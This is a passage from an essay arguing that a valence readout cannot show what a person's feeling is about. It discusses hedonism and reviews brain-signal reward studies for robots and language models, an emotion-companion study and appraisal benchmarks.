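The fourth question differs from the others because Ben wants the slide corrected, which is not a feeling. If the manager corrected it while Ben was asleep, he would have what he wanted before his reading changed. If a drug raised his reading to +4 but nobody corrected the slide, he would feel wonderful without getting what he wanted.

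In online debates about how an AI system could learn human values from the brain, some people have argued that humans generally want things to happen in the world rather than to be in a certain brain state. A system that only tried to produce pleasant brain states might conclude that everyone wants heroin. To avoid this, it would have to learn which circumstances matter, and would probably need to consider what people do as well as what happens in their brains.

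One comparison from these debates is with a simple thermostat, in which a metal spring bends as the temperature changes and opens or closes a switch. Someone who examined only the spring and the switch could not tell whether the thermostat warms the room or cools it, because that depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, what Ben's bad feeling moves him to do depends on how it is connected to his beliefs, plans and workplace, and a reading of −4 does not show those connections.

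Defenders of the brain-based approach reply that everything Ben cares about, including the slide, must be represented somewhere in his brain, so a complete account of his brain would leave nothing out. This may be right, or nearly right, but it doesn't show that a measure of valence, which records only how good or bad Ben feels, would include the slide. Even an observer with access to Ben's thought of the corrected slide would have to work out which slide he meant, and in which file, before they could correct it.

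People sometimes do want a change in how they feel, and the argument goes too far if it denies this. Someone with a migraine mainly wants the pain to stop. Esi, who woke at −4 with nothing in particular wrong, may only want her mood to lift, and Chloe may want both to pass and to be calm enough to sleep. In these cases, a valence readout measures something the person wants changed.

### The hedonist's reply

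Hedonists about well-being hold that how well a life goes for someone depends only on how pleasant and unpleasant their experiences are. A hedonist could accept that Ben wants his name on the slide but say that this matters for Ben's own good only because of how he will feel. If so, a valence readout measures the only thing that matters in itself for Ben's well-being, and what he is angry about matters only as a means to changing how he feels.

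This would bring the third question closer to the second, but it would not make them the same. Tamir and Ford (2012) note that people often equate well-being with pleasure and the absence of pain over time. A hedonist therefore has to consider all of Ben's future readings. If *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are his average valence on successive days, the quantity to maximise is:

*W* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₙ

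Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a relaxation exercise would bring Ben up to −1 today, but he would then average −2 for the next ten days because the slide would still leave out his name. Confronting the manager would take him down to −5 today, but he would then average +1 for the next ten days because the manager would correct the slide.

| Choice | Today | Next ten days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
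| Relaxation exercise | −1 | 10 × (−2) | −21 |
| Confronting the manager | −5 | 10 × (+1) | +5 |

The exercise gives Ben a reading 4 points higher today, but confronting the manager is better by 26 points over the whole period, so a hedonist should encourage him to do that. To make this forecast, the hedonist needs to know that Ben is angry about the slide and that the manager can correct it, since confronting a manager would do nothing for Ana.

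Tamir and Ford found that people who wanted to feel unpleasant emotions when those emotions were useful tended to be happier overall. Differences in intelligence, in how useful people thought the emotions were, or in how well they thought they could regulate them did not explain the pattern. But this is a correlation, and happy people may find it easier to put up with an hour of anger. At most, the finding gives a hedonist another reason not to try to raise every low reading immediately.

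So a hedonist usually needs to know what a feeling is about to choose well, but only because it helps predict how the person will feel later, and anything that predicted this equally well could replace it. If a harmless treatment kept everyone at +4 for life, a hedonist could give it to all four people without finding out what was wrong. No such treatment exists, and even a very good one might have side effects that depend on what the feeling is about. Chloe might not revise without her fear, and Dev might go on lying if he stopped feeling guilty. A hedonist who cares about everyone's experiences would also have to count how the lies affect Dev's friend.

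Many people would consider the imaginary treatment an objection to hedonism. Robert Nozick made a similar point in 1974 when he asked whether we would plug into an "experience machine" that could give us any experiences we liked. Hedonists can reply that people refuse because they distrust the machine or prefer what they are used to, not because something besides experience is good for them. Premise 4 does not require settling this dispute. If hedonism is false, Ben's name on the slide may be good for him whether or not he feels better. If hedonism is true, the premise becomes an empirical claim about how well we can predict his future feelings without knowing what he is angry about.

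Hedonism about well-being does not answer the fourth question either, because it is a theory of what is good for people, not of what they want. A different theory, psychological hedonism, holds that everyone ultimately wants only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. Tamir's negotiation experiment does not refute it, because the people who wanted to be angry expected to be paid, and they may have wanted the money for the pleasure it would bring. But even if Ben ultimately wanted only to feel better, he would still want his name on the slide in order to feel better, and his manager could not learn that from the number.

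## Recovering the object from context, repeated trials and questions

Ben's manager would rarely have only the number. The manager was at the meeting, and could also change something and see whether Ben cheered up, or ask him what was wrong. The best objection to the argument is that even if a reading of −4 does not show what Ben feels bad about, a real system could combine it with other information that does. If that information is always easy to get, the argument is correct but has little practical importance.

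### Controlling what the person is watching

Some researchers control what a person looks at so that they know what the person's brain signal is about. They have used this method to train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually comes to favour the actions that earn more. Part of the reward can be based on the brain activity of someone watching. When people see a robot make a mistake, their EEG tends to show a response called an error-related potential. This response is not a measure of valence, but it has a similar limitation, because detecting it shows that something seemed wrong without showing what it was.

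In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a red can and place it at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. They used EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot in an earlier study. A decoder learned to distinguish recordings made during the robot's errors from the rest, and was right 70 to 90 per cent of the time for most of the 12 people. If the decoder gave a probability *p* that the person had seen an error, the arm received a reward of 1 − *p*, in addition to rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

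Late in training, this arm succeeded in 39 per cent of its attempts. An arm that received only the task rewards and penalties never succeeded, and one that also earned rewards for staying close to an ideal path succeeded in 54 per cent. Kim and colleagues call the two methods that worked comparable, but results varied so much between runs that the size of the gap is uncertain.

Nobody watched the simulated arm. The researchers replayed the old recordings of people's reactions as it moved, and they do not explain how they matched the recordings to its mistakes. If they wrote a rule to match them, the assessment of the arm came from that rule, and the recordings mainly added realistic noise. If they did not match them at all, something other than people's reactions must have caused the improvement. Training another arm on the same recordings in shuffled order would help to show which explanation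 is right.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used recordings of the same 12 people for a similar task and varied the weight *α* of the brain signal:

total reward = task reward + *α* × (0.5 − *p*)

With *α* = 0.3, an 80 per cent probability of error takes 0.09 off the reward. The arm succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts without the brain signal, 37 per cent with *α* = 0.3 and 14 per cent with *α* = 0.5. The researchers think that the heavier weight made the arm too cautious. But in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a thesis on the earlier experiment, the heaviest of three weights, 0.7, worked best. So someone has to decide how much the signal should count in each task.

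Researchers have also tried to use blood flow in the brain this way, though it changes more slowly than electrical activity. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used fNIRS, which shines infrared light through the forehead to track blood flow at the front of the brain. Their 25 participants watched or controlled a program as it moved a block with a robot arm, landed a spacecraft or flew a bird between pipes. When participants were only watching, the researchers sometimes made the program start choosing worse actions partway through an attempt.

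Classifiers then estimated from the recordings how well the program was doing. The table gives the range of F1 scores across tasks. These scores run from 0 to 1, and both missed cases and false alarms lower them.

| What the classifier had to distinguish | Guessing | People it had trained on | New people | New people after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad performance | 0.50 | 0.61–0.72 | 0.44–0.54 | 0.52–0.57 |
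| Good, bad or very bad performance | 0.33 | 0.35–0.51 | 0.26–0.33 | 0.35–0.51 |

For new people, the classifiers did about as well as guessing, or worse. Calibrating them with a fifth of the new person's data helped, though not by much when they only had to tell good performance from bad. The study did not train a program with these predictions.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the signals were about because they had chosen what people would watch. This works only while people pay attention to what they are shown. Participants described watching the spacecraft and the bird as "boring", and Santaniello and colleagues suggest that this may have made the classifiers less accurate. With the bird, the score for distinguishing three levels of performance was 0.35 when people watched and 0.51 when they played. But playing also takes effort and hand movement, which could explain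 some of the difference.

Suppose Ben is watching a robot arm, and a decoder reports an error after 80 per cent of its bad movements and 20 per cent of its good ones. If Ben spends half the time thinking about the slide, and the decoder is equally likely to report an error or no error during that time, the figures become 65 and 35 per cent. The arm would then need nearly six times as many trials to tell good movements from bad ones with the same confidence. It would still eventually learn which movements were good if Ben's thoughts were unrelated to them. But if the red can reminded him of the drink his manager always has in meetings, the arm might learn to avoid the can.

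### Training a language model on readers' brain signals

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, applied the same idea to the language model Llama 3. They used EEG recordings of 12 people who had read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews and judged each as positive, negative or neutral. A decoder built on Llama 3 compared pairs of these sentences, using both the text and the EEG, and had to give the more positive sentence a higher score.

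The decoder was right 82.9 per cent of the time with the EEG and text together, 79.3 per cent with the text alone, and 75.4 per cent with random noise in place of the EEG. Most of its success therefore came from the words people were reading. Adding the EEG removed about a sixth of the errors it made with text alone.

Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to tune GPT-2-large, a small and much older language model, to write text more like the preferred sentence in each pair. The tuned model wrote more positive reviews than before, and did about as well as a version tuned on people's explicit ratings. When they gave it the start of a negative review, "Do we really need a 77-minute film to tell us", it completed the question, then generated "Absolutely!" and more enthusiastic text.

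Harada and Oseki describe the decoder's choices as human preferences, but they had decided in advance that the positive sentence in each pair was the preferred one. A reader might enjoy a witty attack on a bad film more than bland praise, and this method would not reveal that. The researchers knew what each recording was about because they knew which sentence the person was reading, but they assumed which sentence the person preferred.

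A controlled setting can make a signal useful, but the signal still does not show the object of the feeling. When Ben's reading is −4 at home, nobody has chosen what he will think about. Even in the laboratory, researchers know the object only roughly. Someone who reacts as the robot arm passes the lemon may think the arm is too close, too fast or going the wrong way. Finding out which of these matters requires many slightly different movements and a comparison of their rewards.

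### Changing one thing and watching the reading

The same method could work outside the laboratory. Suppose Ben's manager has emailed the slides to the whole department with a note about "my analysis". A system has access to Ben's inbox, his television and a perfect valence sensor. Each evening, it chooses at random whether to hide the email, play a comedy or do nothing. After several weeks, Ben's average reading is −4 on the evenings when the system does nothing and −1 on the evenings when it does either of the other things. The effect of each change is the average with the change minus the average without it:

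effect = −1 − (−4) = 3

Because the system chose at random, these readings are good evidence that both changes make Ben feel better. The comedy takes his mind off the slide, but he does not feel bad about the lack of a comedy. Hiding the email removes a reminder of the slide. Both changes raise the reading by 3 points, so the readings do not show that only the email is connected with what he is angry about. Neither change puts his name on the work, and he would probably object to anyone hiding his email. A system that aimed only to raise the reading could play comedies every evening and never find out about the slide.

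A better series of trials would include changes to the slide itself and follow the readings for longer. The table gives invented but plausible results.

| Change | Reading that evening | Reading a week later | Is Ben's name on the slide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play a comedy for one evening | −1 | −4 | no |
| Hide the email for one evening | −1 | −4 | no |
| The manager adds Ben's name and tells him | −1 | −1 | yes |
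| The manager adds Ben's name but does not tell him | −4 | −4 | yes |
| Ben receives a false message that the manager has added his name | −1 | −1 | no |

The effects of the comedy and of hiding the email wear off, but the effect of the news about the name lasts. If messages from the manager about other things made no difference, an observer would have good reason to think that Ben was angry about the missing name. So trials can sometimes identify an object. But somebody would think to test the name on the slide only if they knew about the meeting and already had a suspicion.

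The last two rows also show that the reading follows what Ben believes about the slide, so a false message raises it as much as a true one. An observer who had only the readings would conclude that the false message had solved the problem.

Trials also take time. Suppose Ben's readings vary from evening to evening with a standard deviation of 2 points. With *n* evenings on which the system makes a change and *n* on which it does not, the standard error of the estimated effect is:

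standard error = √(2 × 2² / *n*)

Ten evenings of each kind give a standard error of 0.89, so an effect of 3 points would stand out clearly. An effect of 1 point would need nine times as many evenings, 90 of each kind, to stand out equally well. By then, Ben might have stopped being angry or found another job.

The most informative changes are often impossible to repeat. The manager cannot credit Ben on some evenings and take the credit back on others without causing new anger. Chloe sits the exam once, and nobody can bring Ana's father back. Repeated trials work much better for Esi's unexplained −4. She could skip her evening coffee on randomly chosen days for two months and see whether she felt better the next morning. If she did, she would know what to change, even though her low mood was not about coffee.

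### Inferring a feeling from what someone says happened

Words can provide much of the missing information in a few seconds. If Ben writes that his manager presented his chart without mentioning him, most readers can guess that he is angry, who he is angry with and why. Language models can often infer the same things.

*PAIR* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a conversational companion that works this way. Nineteen adults used it for 14 days and completed 1,093 sessions. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the same people and sessions, so the two papers count as a single sample.

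In each session, a participant described something that had happened. A language model worked through how the person might appraise the event, including what it meant for their goals and how well they could cope. It then estimated their valence, arousal and dominance on scales from 1 to 9. Participants rated themselves on the same scales without seeing the estimates. In a short conversation, the companion then asked questions, acknowledged the feeling and made a suggestion. Participants rated themselves again afterward.

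The model estimated valence fairly well. Quan and colleagues compared it with the same model without the appraisal steps and with a simpler method that averaged published ratings of the words people had used.

| Method | Correlation with people's own valence ratings | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging word ratings | 0.32 | 1.68 |
| Language model without appraisal steps | 0.64 | 1.33 |
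| Language model with appraisal steps | 0.68 | 1.20 |

The appraisal steps helped, but most of the improvement over word ratings came from the model's ability to interpret the whole description. The correlation with people's own ratings was 0.54 for dominance and only 0.24 for arousal. The companion converted speech to text before making its estimates, so it could not use tone of voice. One participant said it took her emotions "way too extreme", and another distinguished venting from actually being angry.

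The companion starts with an event and estimates how bad it felt. To find an object, a valence sensor would have to do the reverse and infer the event from how bad someone felt. The companion's success does not count against premise 2, because many different events could still lead to the same estimate.

It does support the objection in another way, because a system that has the story may hardly need the sensor. The estimates account for about 46 per cent of the variation in people's ratings without any measurement of the face, body or brain. But besides the story, the companion used a profile of each person, an earlier event they had rated and notes from previous sessions.

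Quan and colleagues did not score how often the companion correctly identified what a feeling was about. The nearest evidence is from interviews, where 14 of the 19 participants described cases in which it had inferred feelings or causes that they had not put into emotion words. One valued learning "what was responsible" for an emotion she could not name. But the companion might just have offered a plausible explanation that the person then accepted.

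Participants also rated how well the companion had understood them, and their ratings were almost unrelated to how accurately it had estimated their valence. They felt understood when it clarified the situation and acknowledged their emotion before giving advice. This suggests that a companion could estimate someone's valence exactly and still seem not to understand them.

On average, participants' valence rose by about half a point during a session, and by 1.3 points when it started at 4 or below. There was no comparison group, so these increases do not show that the conversation helped. People may have felt better because they described the problem, or because very low ratings tend to be followed by higher ones. The four kinds of guidance, such as rethinking the situation or turning to something else, also had similar effects on valence. Even with 1,093 before-and-after comparisons, the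 study therefore could not show what raised valence.

### Tests of whether models understand appraisals

A model can estimate how bad an event felt without knowing how the person saw it. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) tested appraisals directly, using 1,000 accounts of recent emotional events, each about 95 words long. The writers explained how they saw the event, rated 22 aspects of their appraisal and chose words for what they felt. Five other people read each of 500 accounts and answered the same questions on the writer's behalf. Their answers were the human baseline for six language models.

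The stronger models matched or beat the observers on some tasks. They did less well at explaining how the writer had appraised the event, and all six had difficulty recognising positive emotions. They also failed to capture how much people's appraisals of the same event differed. A model like this would probably predict that Faisal was angry at losing his job, and it might predict the same for Grace, who was ashamed. The six models tested included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and newer ones may do better.

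Sun and colleagues also replaced a writer's explanation with one by an observer who had judged the event differently, to test whether a model's predictions changed in the expected direction. The models that predicted emotions best were not always the most sensitive to this change, so some of them may have relied on associations, such as the one between funerals and sadness, rather than on what the event meant to the person.

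The accounts already said what had happened, so these tests were mostly about how someone saw a known event. If Ben had written about both the slide and his brother's unpaid loan, a model would also have had to work out which one was bothering him.

In *From Surface to Depth*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) introduced CogEmo-Bench, in which models have to name the emotion of a person in a video clip and explain six aspects of it, including who is responsible, whether the person can cope and what they are inclined to do. A program measures how similar each explanation is in meaning to a reference answer, and the appraisal score is the average similarity, multiplied by 100.

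| Model | Emotions named correctly | Appraisal score |
|---|---|---|
| VideoChat-Flash | 55.4% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 63.1% | 46.1 |
| CogEmo-MoE | 71.4% | 70.6 |

VideoChat-Flash named emotions better than GPT-5.2 did, but scored almost zero on appraisals. A missing explanation scores zero, so the low score may only mean that its answers were very short. Even so, a helper given only the right emotion word would not learn who the person blamed. The researchers trained their own model, CogEmo-MoE, on examples made by the same process as the reference answers, so its lead may partly come from training on similar wording.

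The score has other weaknesses. "He blames his manager" and "He blames his brother" are similar sentences, so a model could name the wrong person and still score fairly well. The main results compare the models only with one another, not with people. The reference answers were also outsiders' interpretations. A program wrote them, trained volunteers and experts checked and revised them, and nobody asked the people in the clips what they had felt or why.

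### Asking the person

Sun and colleagues asked the writers themselves and used their answers as the standard for judging both observers and models. Quan and colleagues did the same with valence. These studies can show how close an inference comes to the person's own answer, but they cannot show that inferring is more accurate than asking.

Asking helps mainly because people can say things nobody would have guessed. A model that read about the slide would probably conclude that Ben wanted credit for his work. If someone asked him, he might say that he had given up on the manager and wanted to change teams. Most of the companion's users valued its follow-up questions, and one said that it had a good grasp of her situation after "going back and forth three, four times". Users corrected it about their emotions, but also about the circumstances and the kind of help they wanted. One said, "sometimes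 you just want something to listen to you."

Asking questions often takes little time. The median session with the companion, including the conversation, lasted less than three minutes. For CAREBench, each account with the writer's own answers cost £4.20, and each set of answers from an observer cost £1.68, but the £4.20 also covered writing the account. For a decision about someone's job or medical treatment, the extra cost of asking would be trivial.

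Repeated questions are a greater burden, and a system that does not remember the answers makes people give them again. The companion's users wrote about 3.4 per cent less each day, so by the end of the two weeks their descriptions were about a third shorter. Some had learned to be concise, but at least one shared less because the advice had become repetitive. Twelve participants said the companion forgot things they had told it, and nine said their corrections did not last or that they had stopped making them.

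Asking every time is sometimes impractical. In the first robot experiment, the arm trained for 150,000 time steps. At two seconds per answer, someone would need more than 83 hours to judge them all. An automatic signal makes more sense there, but the researcher could still begin by asking what the person wants the robot to avoid.

People's answers can also be wrong or incomplete. The stocking experiment showed that people may be mistaken about what caused a feeling, and they are sometimes mistaken about its object too. Dev may not want to admit that he lied, least of all to the friend he lied to, so his answer can depend as much on who asks as on what they ask. Three of the companion's users told it private things that they would hesitate to tell other people. Asking can also change the feeling; one participant found that writing a problem down made it seem smaller. Some people, such as infants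 and heavily sedated patients, cannot answer at all.

A helper can check an answer by acting on it. Suppose Ben says he is angry about the slide, and the manager adds his name to it and tells him. If he is still at −4 a week later, either something else is wrong or the slide was only part of it. When the manager asks again, Ben explains that two colleagues knew the chart was his but said nothing in the meeting. The manager had a reason to ask again because of the reading, but learned about the colleagues only from Ben.
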